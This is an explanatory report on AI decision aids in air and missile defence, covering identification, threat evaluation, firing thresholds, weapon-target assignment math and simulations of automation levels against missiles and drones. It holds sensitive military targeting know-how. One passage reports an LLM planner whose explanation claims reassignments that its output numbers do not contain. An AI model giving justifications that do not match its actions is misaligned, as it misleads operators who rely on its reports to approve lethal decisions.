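# AI decision aids for human operators in air and missile defence

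## What happens in an air defence engagement and where a decision aid fits

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones that approach a ship, base or city, and stopping those that come to attack. Crews work at radar consoles and may have many minutes or only seconds to decide whether to fire. A decision aid is software that gives the crew an assessment, prediction or recommendation and leaves some or all of the decision to a person. Older aids label objects and rank them by danger, while newer ones also predict the outcome of each possible response. Much of the debate over these aids is about whether the person who must approve or can veto their advice catches errors when time is short.

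Decision aids grew out of the change from guns to guided missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer, describes the old gun crews as putting up a "curtain of steel" against anything that threatened them, with little coordination between units. That changed from the 1950s on, because guided missiles cost too much to fire in bulk. Commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, and had to keep those missiles away from their own fighters. A later Army command system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should engage which target. Patriot, the missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, built part of that logic into the weapon itself.

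### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing on it and assessing the result. Services divide this sequence differently, but the underlying work is much the same. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Antiair Warfare* (2021) lists detection, identification, evaluation, weapons control and destruction. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, by Jones, Kress and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School (2020), uses the joint targeting sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

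An engagement starts with a detection, usually by radar but sometimes by another aircraft or a soldier looking up. Hills and the curve of the Earth hide low-flying objects from radars on the ground, and the Marine Corps warns its officers not to assume that they will detect everything. Software then joins successive detections into a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity.

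Identification comes next, and it is the hard part. Positive identification relies on the object's appearance, radar signature, transmissions, or reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. Procedural identification relies on where and how the object flies, for instance whether it keeps to an agreed corridor at an agreed height. Crews generally combine the two. Friendly aircraft on their way out are fairly easy to identify, since a controller has just handled their departure. Returning aircraft are harder because they head towards the defended area, as an attacker would. They may also still be flying the evasive manoeuvres they used to get past enemy defences, and battle damage may have left them unable to hold the planned route or communicate.

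The crew or its software then ranks the tracks by estimating whether each one is hostile and how much harm it could do, a step called threat evaluation. The next step, weapon assignment, is choosing which interceptors to fire at which threats. The choice depends on what is in range and what else is flying nearby. The Marine Corps tells controllers to line up a second weapon in case the first one fails. Someone approves the shot or lets it go ahead, and the interceptor launches. The crew then assesses whether the threat is gone and fires again if it is not and time remains.

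A decision aid can sit at any or all of these points. In the design of Jones and colleagues, the aid receives the first detection and asks the sensors for more data. It confirms the detection, calls for an updated track, and checks which weapons are free and where friendly forces are. After these steps, it passes on an order to fire, and it can issue another if the target survives. In an arrangement like this, an early error carries through to later steps. If the software has wrongly labelled an airliner as hostile, it may rank the track and choose a missile correctly for a hostile aircraft, and an operator who checks only the final recommendation will then find nothing wrong with it.

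### Who sits at the consoles, and what the rules ask of them

A Patriot crew works in a van called the engagement control station. The tactical control officer authorises fire and an enlisted operator launches the missile, according to *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on operator training in the Fort Sill Tribune, an Army newspaper. The operators' course lasts almost 20 weeks and includes simulated air battles, and some graduates go straight to deployed units. An instructor told the newspaper that an 18-year-old may end up in charge of the system.

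The crew in the van is at the bottom of a longer chain of command. The U.S. Army's air defence field manual, FM 3-01 (December 2020), divides a fire control team's work into managing the battle, keeping the air picture clear, identifying tracks, carrying out engagement decisions and maintaining the networks. One person may do several of these jobs when things are quiet. The engagement authority is the commander above the team who has the right to order or permit a shot and may delegate that right downwards.

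Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a force may open fire. For air defence they include hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may treat a track as an enemy. An aircraft may meet them by beginning an attack, by appearing to take up an attack posture, or by failing to give the proper friendly code. A drone may meet them by watching friendly forces. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile from the start because their flight path is distinctive. The criteria for aircraft leave much more room for error, because a crew must judge whether an aircraft "appears" to be in an attack posture, and an airliner cannot give a military code.

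What a crew may do with an unidentified track depends on the weapons control status:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a proper order from above.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only on tracks that the crew has identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** fire on any track that the crew has not positively identified as friendly.

Operators may therefore fire on an unidentified radar contact under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The Army takes these definitions from a joint doctrine publication. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that the Pentagon reissued that publication in April 2023.

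Commanders also choose how much to centralise control. Under centralised control, a fire unit needs permission from a higher headquarters for each engagement, which the Army uses to lower the risk of firing on its own or allied forces. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception, which raises the chance of hitting an attacker as soon as it comes into range. A unit that loses all communications decides alone, within the rules it already has. Even in normal conditions, crews of Avenger, a vehicle with short-range missiles, and of the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds generally work on authority delegated to the lowest level, because their targets arrive too fast for them to request permission and wait for a reply.

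### In the loop and on the loop

An air defence system with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. This narrow meaning of "in the loop" is the useful one in air defence, but writers outside the military use the phrase more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any arrangement in which people take an active part by giving feedback, checking output or making decisions. The paper traces one of the phrase's roots to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person's task is to authorise consequential actions.

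Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer. In both Gulf wars, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles automatically while operators monitored. A supervisor can use a fire control order, "engage hold", to prevent the system from automatically engaging a specified target. The Army uses this order mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target.

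The two arrangements differ in practice when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, confused or late, the system does not fire when the operator is in the loop, but it does when the operator is on the loop. Moving a crew from one arrangement to the other therefore changes which mistake hesitation leads to, even if the software and the people stay the same.

### The ten-level scale

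"In" and "on" are coarse terms, and researchers often use a finer scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered one as part of a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Sheridan had published a version in 1992, which Hawley and colleagues adapted for air defenders. In paraphrase it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
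|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
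| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose a cruise missile is flying low towards an air base that has two missile batteries and a gun. At level 3, the software discards the options that cannot work in time and shows the operator the remaining two: an interceptor from the northern battery now, or the gun in the last few kilometres. The operator picks one and gives the orders. At level 5, the screen shows a single proposal, to fire two interceptors from the northern battery, and the system fires only if the operator presses "approve". At level 7, the system fires and then tells the operator which track it fired on. The operator may be able to stop the next launch, but had no say over the first. At level 10, the system detects, selects and fires on targets for as long as it finds them, whatever the operator does.

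Level 5 is a human in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest example of a human on the loop. A weapon system seldom has a single level, though. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A battery may build its tracks without human involvement and still wait for approval before it launches. This matters for catching errors, because the person who approves the launch at level 5 may be relying on an identification that the software made at level 10.

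The scale also omits how much time the operator has. At level 5, an operator with five minutes can look into the track before approving, but one with four seconds can do little except approve or refuse. The scale also doesn't show how automation changes the operator's job. Hawley and colleagues argue that it turns operators into supervisors of processes, who tend to lose their skills through lack of use and to lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next.

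### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias occurs when operators rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves, and so follow its wrong advice or miss what it fails to report. An operator may fire on a track that the aid has labelled hostile even though flight data on the same screen indicate otherwise, or overlook an incoming missile because the aid raised no alert.

Complacency is a slackening of attention. After weeks in which the aid has been right, an operator stops looking at the raw radar data and monitors the system less closely than the job requires. Mitchell and colleagues list complacency and excessive trust in the machine's output as separate obstacles to oversight. The two overlap when a complacent operator misses something that the machine also missed, but the distinction is useful because an alert operator watching the screen during an attack can still give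 a machine's label too much weight. Measures against boredom on a long watch would do little to prevent that.

### The time budget

How much anyone can check depends on the time budget, which is the seconds or minutes left to decide after subtracting sensor delays and interceptor flight time. A first estimate from simple geometry assumes that a threat flies straight at the defended point at speed *v* and that the radar detects it at range *D*. The defenders must hit it at range *R* or farther, with an interceptor that launches from the defended point and averages speed *u*.

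The interceptor needs *R*/*u* seconds to reach the meeting point. In that time the threat covers *vR*/*u*. The launch must therefore come while the threat is still at least *R* + *vR*/*u* away, which is *R*(1 + *v*/*u*). The threat takes (*D* − *R*(1 + *v*/*u*))/*v* seconds to fly from first detection to that range. With *L* for the delays in the system, the time to decide is:

*T* = (*D* − *R*(1 + *v*/*u*))/*v* − *L*

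In an invented example, a radar detects a missile 30 km away, approaching at 300 m/s. The interceptor averages 900 m/s and must hit the missile at least 5 km away. The missile travels a third as far as the interceptor in the same time, so the interceptor must launch before the missile is within 5 × (1 + 1/3), or about 6.7 km. The missile reaches that range about 78 seconds after detection. System delays take 10 of those seconds, which leaves about 68 for the decision.

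That allows for one shot. If the crew wants room for a second, with 5 seconds to see whether the first one worked, the first hit must happen earlier. The missile covers 1.5 km in those 5 seconds, so the first interceptor has to meet it at about 8.2 km, and the crew has to launch when it is about 10.9 km out. The budget falls to about 54 seconds. Small changes in the threat do far more damage than that:

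| Case | One shot | Room for a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 68 s | 54 s |
| Missile twice as fast (600 m/s) | 26 s | 9 s |
| Detection at half the range (15 km) | 18 s | 4 s |

People have to notice the track, question its identity, call a headquarters if the mode of control requires it, read the aid's advice and decide, all within these times. The formula is rough because real missiles turn, dive and change speed. Jones and colleagues made similar simplifications, assuming straight paths and constant speeds. They added a quarter of a second for each network message and one second between order and launch, and their simulated engagements lasted from about a minute and a half to nearly an hour. For the tightest situations, they describe a ship under attack by several missiles, where the aid might fire on its own as a last resort if the operator has not responded by preset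 points.

### Two opposite errors

A crew can err by firing too late or not at all, which lets a weapon through, or by shooting down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, as the American cruiser USS Vincennes did with Iran Air 655 in 1988. For a given amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A weapons free order makes an attacker less likely to get through but puts more friendly aircraft at risk, and a weapons tight order does the reverse.

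Losing time is worse than moving along that trade-off, because it leaves the crew with less evidence. There are fewer radar updates, perhaps no second IFF query, and no chance to reach the pilot by radio. In a toy model, each radar update adds independent evidence to a score. After *n* updates, the scores of attackers and friends form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 0.8√*n* apart. The crew fires when the score passes the midpoint between them. After 16 updates, it lets through about 5% of attackers and fires on about 5% of friends. After 4 updates, both figures are about 21%. To let through only 5% of attackers after 4 updates, the commander must lower the firing threshold so far that the crew fires on half of all friends.

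The toy model overstates the value of waiting because it treats updates as independent, which real updates are not. If the software has attached the wrong identity to a track, the operator will see the same error every time they check the label. Extra time then helps only if the operator uses it to check another source.

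## Theory: how an aid turns radar tracks into predicted outcomes and advice

An aid calculates how dangerous each track is and what each response would probably achieve, then bases its advice on the results. The mathematics is mostly simple, but getting the input numbers is harder, and a recommendation may appear on screen without them.

### Threat evaluation by rules

Threat evaluation uses signs of an object's capability and intent. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) lists type, speed and weapons as signs of capability, and heading, altitude and speed as hints of intent. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, treats proximity as a separate group of inputs. Intent always has to be inferred, because radar measures position and motion.

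The oldest way to combine these inputs is a set of rules that experts write. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) describes a system that sorts air threats into low, medium and high. It rates a close, fast, low-flying target of a very lethal type, apparently on a strike mission, as a high threat, and a distant, slow, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft as a low one. The rules are "fuzzy", which means that a range of 40 km can be partly "close" and partly "far". Designers write the rules for extreme cases, and the software interpolates between those cases.

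Users of that system also enter a "conflict level", from 0 for peacetime to 1 for full-scale war, which changes how the software interprets a target's intent. Two crews using different settings could therefore see different labels for the same aircraft flying the same path, and they could not tell from the label alone whether it resulted from the aircraft's behaviour or the setting.

*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) derives its weights from expert opinion. Experts compare factors two at a time, judging, for instance, whether speed matters more than range and by how much, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. A second procedure then ranks the tracks by how close each is to an extreme reference case.

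Crews can read rules like these, and a commander can object to one. But "high" is not a probability, so nobody can use it to weigh the chance that the track is friendly against the damage it would do if it were hostile.

### Bayesian inference and the silent track

Bayesian inference starts from how common hostile tracks are and adjusts that figure as evidence comes in. Suppose that 5% of the tracks in a sector are hostile and the rest are friendly. Suppose also that 99% of the hostile tracks fail to answer an IFF query, as do 10% of the friendly ones because their equipment is broken or wrongly set.

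Out of 1,000 tracks, 50 are hostile, and on average 49.5 of those stay silent. Of the 950 friends, 95 stay silent. The probability that a silent track is hostile is therefore 49.5/144.5, or 34%. Although 99% of hostile tracks stay silent, about two silent tracks in three are friends, because friends far outnumber hostile tracks.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a track is hostile start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. Silence is 9.9 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend (0.99/0.10), so it multiplies the odds by 9.9, to 0.52, which is a probability of 34%. If half of all tracks were hostile, as they might be during a raid, the starting odds would be 1 and a silent track would have a 91% probability of being hostile. The starting odds therefore play the same role as the "conflict level" in the rule-based system, except that an analyst can check them against a count of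 past tracks.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If 60% of hostiles but only 10% of friends fly outside the agreed corridor, a silent track outside the corridor has odds of 0.52 × 6, or 3.1, which is a probability of 76%. This calculation is valid only if the two clues are independent, and battle damage can both silence a friend's transponder and force it out of the corridor. If 40% of silent friends are outside the corridor, the second clue multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability is 44%. The error is larger if software queries a dead transponder twice and counts the two silences as independent, which would raise the probability from 34% to 84% with no new evidence.

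Armed forces have built standards and software around this method. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), an edition since replaced, has a chapter on combining sources that depend on each other. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, an Airbus paper, adds newer sources, such as the reported positions of friendly forces, to IFF, data links and sensors that pick up a target's own emissions. *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) moves from identifying targets to evaluating the threat they pose. A Bayesian network links quantities such as type, speed and intent by probabilities, and can still give an estimate when some observations are imperfect.

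An operator can catch a double-counted clue only by seeing which clues the aid used. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a prototype built on a draft of the NATO standard. The prototype recommends an identity and gives whatever explanation the operator wants.

### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier gets its rules from tracks whose identities are already known. Developers adjust it until its scores match those identities. It can pick up combinations of speed, height and turning that no expert wrote down, but its scores are reliable only for traffic that resembles the training data. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

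This can happen without any fault in the classifier, as with the silent track. If developers train the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, a common way to balance a dataset, it will learn that a silent track has a 91% probability of being hostile. It will still give that figure in a sector where the correct probability is 34%.

Many classifiers identify an aircraft's type and assess its threat in a later step. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) adds up the belief assigned to the types in each of three groups, which designers have defined as low, medium and high threat. A fighter raises the threat estimate more than an airliner does. The method can also assign belief to a set of types, such as "fighter or bomber", when the data cannot distinguish them.

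A single percentage may not show how much evidence lies behind it. A score of 50% may mean that two good sensors disagree, in which case the operator should find out which one is wrong, or that the software has almost no evidence, in which case the operator needs another sensor or more time. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues for showing the operator ignorance and ambiguity as well as uncertainty.

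### When firing is worth it

A probability becomes a decision only when someone puts a cost on each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that the track is hostile, *F* the cost of hitting a friend and *H* the cost of letting a hostile through. Assume for the moment that interceptors never miss. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, since it does harm only if the track is a friend. Holding fire has an expected cost of *qH*. Firing is the better choice when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to:

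*q*/(1 − *q*) > *F*/*H*

Firing is justified only if the odds that the track is hostile exceed the harm of hitting a friend divided by the harm of letting a hostile through. An interceptor that hits only 70% of the time does not change this threshold, because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm of firing by the same proportion.

If hitting a friend and letting a hostile through are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability that a track is hostile exceeds 50%. If hitting a friend is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%, and if letting a hostile through is ten times as bad, it falls to 9%. The crew should fire on the silent track, at 34%, only in the last case, so two rational crews with the same radar picture can make opposite decisions if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

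The inequality compares firing now with never firing. A crew with time left can also wait for better evidence, and a crew short of interceptors must consider that firing one now leaves fewer for later threats.

Commanders judge how bad it would be to let an attacker through or to hit a friend, but they mostly express these judgements through rules of engagement and the weapons control status, not as numbers. A weapons free order, for example, makes sense only where letting an attacker through is much worse than hitting a friend, or where friends are very unlikely to be present. Software needs a ratio or threshold, and if no commander supplies one, it uses the developer's default. An operator who approves a recommendation accepts the ratio behind it, even if the screen doesn't show it. CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use such aids, and prepare those forces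 to adapt the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

### Sharing out the interceptors

With several threats in the air, an aid also has to decide which interceptor goes where. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Each threat *j* has a value *V*ⱼ, here the damage it would do if it got through. Interceptor *i* hits threat *j* with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the aid assigns that interceptor to that threat and 0 if it does not. The aid looks for the assignment that minimises:

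Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

The product is the chance that every interceptor fired at threat *j* misses, and the sum is the expected loss over all threats. Each interceptor can go to only one threat.

Suppose a crew faces two threats, A worth 10 and B worth 6, and has three interceptors that each hit with probability 0.7. Two shots at A both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and one shot at B misses with probability 0.3. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7, the lowest possible in a single salvo. Firing one at A and two at B gives 3.5, and firing one at each while keeping one in reserve gives 4.8.

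Holding a round in reserve therefore reduces the expected value saved by 2.1 points. The round would save 0.7 times the value of a later threat, so holding it back is worthwhile only if the crew expects further attacks worth more than 3 points, such as a better than even chance of another threat like B. The basic formula covers only the threats already on the screen, so it cannot show whether to hold the round back.

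If A is the silent track from earlier, with a 34% probability of being hostile, the value at stake falls from 10 to 3.4. The best use of three shots is then one at A and two at B. If the calculation also includes the harm of hitting a friend, the crew may do better not to fire at A at all.

There are eight ways to assign three interceptors to two threats, but about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 interceptors to 20 threats. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that this assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* cites that proof as the reason most methods look for good answers instead of the best one. When *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* appeared in 2007, exact methods, which find the best answer, could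 not yet handle even 20 weapons against 20 targets.

The proof concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary ones have turned out to be manageable. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had taken hours, and handled 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop. Their method starts with a short list of "patterns", each a set of weapons to fire at one target. It finds the best combination on the list, searches for a new pattern that would improve it, adds that pattern, and repeats until no new pattern helps. If the answer then contains fractions of a weapon, the method splits the problem into cases and continues.

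Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran a version of this calculation on a desktop computer. It took about half a second for 400 weapons against 400 targets, about three minutes for 10,000 against 10,000, and almost 20 minutes in the slowest case, 7,500 weapons against 5,000 targets. No single crew faces anything on that scale, so the calculation itself would fit within even the tightest time budget worked out earlier, 4 seconds.

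### Looking between shots

A crew that has time to see the result of its first shots can reduce the expected loss with the same number of interceptors. In the example, the crew could fire one interceptor at A and one at B, check the results, and fire the third at whichever survives, or at A if both do. The expected loss falls to about 1.8, and 49% of the time both first shots hit and one interceptor is left over.

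Pytlak and colleagues tested the same idea over three rounds of fire. After each round, their software removed the destroyed targets, replanned all the remaining rounds and carried out only the next one. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, checking between rounds roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets, from about 2,460 to 1,280. The number of surviving targets stayed at about 40, so the gain came from saving weapons for the more valuable targets. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking brought no gain because every weapon already had an obvious use. In the simulation, no new threats arrived after the start, and the defenders always knew which targets they had destroyed.

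In their model, the defender also fires every interceptor it has if any target remains at the end. Pytlak and colleagues note that real defenders do not do this, and suggest adding a penalty for each shot. Without it, an aid built on the formula would advise a crew to fire all its remaining interceptors at the last surviving drone.

Changing the objective can change the advice too. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three aims: clearing the attack as fast as possible, destroying everything by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on targets already hit. In one case, the defender has four interceptors per round against two threats. A single shot misses the harder threat with probability 0.7 and the easier one with probability 0.4. Firing two shots at each clears both threats in the first round 43% of the time. Firing three at the harder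 threat and one at the easier does so only 39% of the time, but wastes slightly fewer shots. Either plan can be right, depending on the aim, and an operator who sees only the advice to fire three shots at the harder threat cannot tell which aim it serves.

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds a limit on the risk of losing the protected object. If a commander in the first example allowed at most a 10% chance of A getting through, the limit would rule out the plan to fire once at each threat and hold a round back, no matter how many attackers might follow.

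Simple rules can come close to the best plan. In *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, Hong (2026) proves that spreading shots as evenly as possible is optimal when all threats are alike, all interceptors are alike, and the crew fires one salvo. With 21 interceptors that hit 80% of the time and 10 threats, an average of 3.7% of the threats get through with an even spread, against 17.4% with random assignment. Chen and colleagues found that an even spread stayed within 15% of the optimum on average in small cases with unequal threats, and that rules which place each shot where it helps most came within about 1%. As a rough check without a computer, an operator can question any plan that concentrates shots on one of several similar threats.

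### From an order to a set of outcomes

In the example of A and B, an aid could simply display "fire two at A, one at B". An outcome-oriented recommendation shows what each option would probably lead to. Suppose also that a friendly helicopter is near B's path, and that each interceptor fired at B has a 2% chance of hitting it. The display could then look like this:

| Option | Expected loss | Interceptors left | Risk to the helicopter |
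|---|---|---|---|
| Two at A, one at B | 2.7 | 0 | 2% |
| One at A, two at B | 3.5 | 0 | 4% |
| One at each, keep one | 4.8 | 1 | 2% |
| Two at A, keep one | 6.9 | 1 | 0% |
| One at each, look, then fire at a survivor | 1.8 | 0, or 1 if both hit | 2.4% |

Given only the order, the operator can either approve or refuse it. The table shows that removing all risk to the helicopter would raise the expected loss from 2.7 to 6.9, and that there is a better plan if time allows a second look. An operator who has information the software lacks, for example that the helicopter has just turned away, can also use the table to take that into account.

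Expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes. Under the first option it is 2.7 points, but the crew will actually lose 0, 6, 10 or 16. The chance of losing nothing is 64%, and the chance that A gets through is 9%. A display that gave those two probabilities would describe the gamble better than one that gave only the expected loss.

The aid can work out the table directly for an example this small. In a real engagement it would usually run many simulations of each course of action, which is a complete option with its weapons, timing and routes. Each run draws at random which tracks are hostile, how they fly and which shots hit, then adds up the damage. The aid then averages the damage across the runs for each option. Israel's Iron Dome makes a much narrower prediction when it estimates where a rocket will land. Jones and colleagues (2020) called the prediction of consequences a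 new frontier because most earlier work had gone into collecting and merging data. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) traces the idea further back to Deep Green, a concept for simulating the possible futures of an operation and alerting the commander when events departed from the plan.

### Planners that learn, and planners that write

In reinforcement learning, software learns to make choices by trial and error, playing through many simulated attacks and shifting towards the choices that led to less damage. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained such a system for 80 million steps to decide which of 50 drones each of four weapons should aim at. The drones were heading for an area with three protected zones of different value. The simulated sensors correctly recognised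 a medium-sized explosive charge only 40% of the time.

Over 500 test attacks, the trained system held damage to 40.7% of the possible maximum, about a fifth less than the 52.1% under a hand-written rule that weighed each drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and their value. The weapons were also locked onto a target for 67% of the time, against 53% under the rule. Palmas did not compare the system with an optimiser of the kind described above, so the gain may be due as much to the rule being weak as to the trained system being good. The drones followed paths fixed in advance, so they never reacted to the defence.

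Palmas intends the system as an adviser, with a person approving or changing its list of priorities. The test involved no people. The drones start about 100 metres from the nearest zone, and the fastest fly at 30 m/s, so they can arrive in little more than three seconds. With so little time, an operator could perhaps approve a general policy of protecting the most valuable zone first, but not each choice of target.

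Language models may be able to take in a situation described in words and numbers without anyone having to set weights. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the distances, speeds, threat levels and priorities in a simulated attack by ten targets on three sites, and asked it for a list matching ten interceptors to the targets. Each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and standard algorithms did about equally well.

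The experiment used a single two-dimensional scenario in which no target manoeuvred. The published procedure also takes its first assignment from the Hungarian algorithm, a classical method that finds the best one-to-one matching, and the prompt tells the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. When targets fly straight, a program that only repeated its input could succeed. The experiment shows that a control loop can still work with a language model in it, but not whether the model contributes anything. Much stronger models exist now, and exercises have since set AI planners beside human staff.

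In the sample exchange that Autenrieb and Ostermann print to illustrate the format, the ten numbers in the model's reply are identical to the previous assignment in the prompt. Yet according to the explanation below them, the model reassigned two interceptors. This may just be a mistake in the illustration, but an operator with only seconds to decide would probably read the explanation without comparing the numbers. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge such models, since they may make overconfident errors.

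According to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, language-model planners return a plan quickly but without a tested probability that the plan will break a stated limit, such as a cap on losses. An outcome-oriented display needs this kind of probability in its last column.

### How far to trust the numbers

An aid's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the tracks it rates as 90% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is seeking software that issues "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Engineers can time the alerts on a test bench, but to check whether the scores are calibrated, they need a record of what the objects really were.

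There are few records to check an aid's scores against, especially the near-certain scores that matter most. Suppose an aid rates 300 tracks as 99.9% likely to be hostile, and all 300 turn out to be hostile. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with an error rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the score implies. CSET notes that data about combat are scarce, and a new weapon or enemy makes part of the old data irrelevant.

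Outcome-oriented advice is more exposed to this problem than a plain order. If the interceptors in the example hit 40% of the time instead of 70%, two at A and one at B is still the best salvo, so a plain order would still be right. But the expected loss is 7.2, not 2.7, and a crew that relied on the predicted outcome might turn down help it needed. Simulations are also sensitive to such assumptions. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), the defence stopped 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs without random effects, where an attacker counted as stopped once a defender came close enough. With random effects, some attackers occasionally broke through.

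Enemies also choose their actions and can change them once they learn how the defence works. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models. A ballistic missile's path after its engine stops is largely the first kind, and a pilot's next turn is the second. In the IFF example, if half of the hostile aircraft learned to imitate a friendly reply, a track with a friendly reply would be hostile in about one case in 35, up from one in 1,700, but the software would keep showing the old figure until someone noticed the change.

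None of the formulas includes the operator. They identify the best option and assume that someone carries it out. If the operator approves everything, the results match those of the automatic system with an added delay. A veto improves the results only if the operator stops bad shots more often than good ones, which depends partly on how the advice is worded. For the silent track, a display could accurately show "34% hostile", "66% friendly" or "no IFF reply". The first two are mathematically equivalent, but the theory doesn't predict which of the three would lead a tired operator to hold fire.

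## Simulation: how much automation the clock demands

A simulation can include the operator by giving each decision a duration and checking whether the crew finishes before the threat arrives. Jones and colleagues did this at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2020. In their simulation, people had time to make every decision against a distant drone, but software had to make them all against the fastest missile. The most useful result is that, for a threat between those extremes, the steps that seemed to need a person most were the ones that had to be automated further. The study's numbers are less reliable because Jones and colleagues had no measurements of how long people take.

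### Seventeen steps and a risk matrix

Jones and colleagues broke the sequence from find to assess into 17 steps. They rated each step from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to go wrong if automated, and again on how bad the consequences would be. They then used a NASA risk matrix to combine the two ratings into a single value of up to 25, which set the step's level on the ten-level automation scale.

| Risk value | Level | Steps |
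|---|---|---|
| Low (under 6) | 10 | Collect data; accept the first detection; identify an emerging threat; ask the sensors for more; update the track; list the ways to engage; issue orders |
| Moderate-low (under 12) | 7 | Classify the target; locate it; validate the detection; validate the target; assess whether the threat is gone* |
| Moderate (under 20) | 5 | Prioritise the target*; attack*; authorise a second attack* |
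| High (20 or more) | 3 | Check for friendly forces nearby*; select the attack* |

*Steps that the authors later had to automate further.

A person decides at levels 3 and 5, while the software acts by itself at levels 7 and 10. The check for friendly forces was the only step with the worst possible rating for consequences, because an error there could be catastrophic for the defenders' own side.

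The ratings are the authors' judgement, and a small change in them can move a step from the machine to a person. They gave classifying the target a 4 for consequences but only a 1 for likelihood, which put it at level 7. A 2 for likelihood would have given it the same risk value as prioritising the target, and a person would have had to approve each classification. A 2 would be easy to justify, because identification is the hard part of an engagement.

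### Three threats, a thousand runs each

The simulation uses the time each threat would take to arrive after detection, calculated from public figures for the speeds and ranges of missiles, drones and radars. It covers three cases and runs each setting 1,000 times, varying the durations at random by up to 10% either way.

| Threat | Time to arrival | Automation | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone | 58.65 min | Level 1 for every step | 100% |
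| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | Levels set by risk | 0% |
| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | Six steps raised | 100% |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile | 1.51 min | Level 10 for every step | 83.5% |

With automation levels set by risk, the DF-21D hit its target in every run while the crew was still selecting an attack. Raising the level of six steps let the defenders finish in time in every run, taking 8.08 minutes on average.

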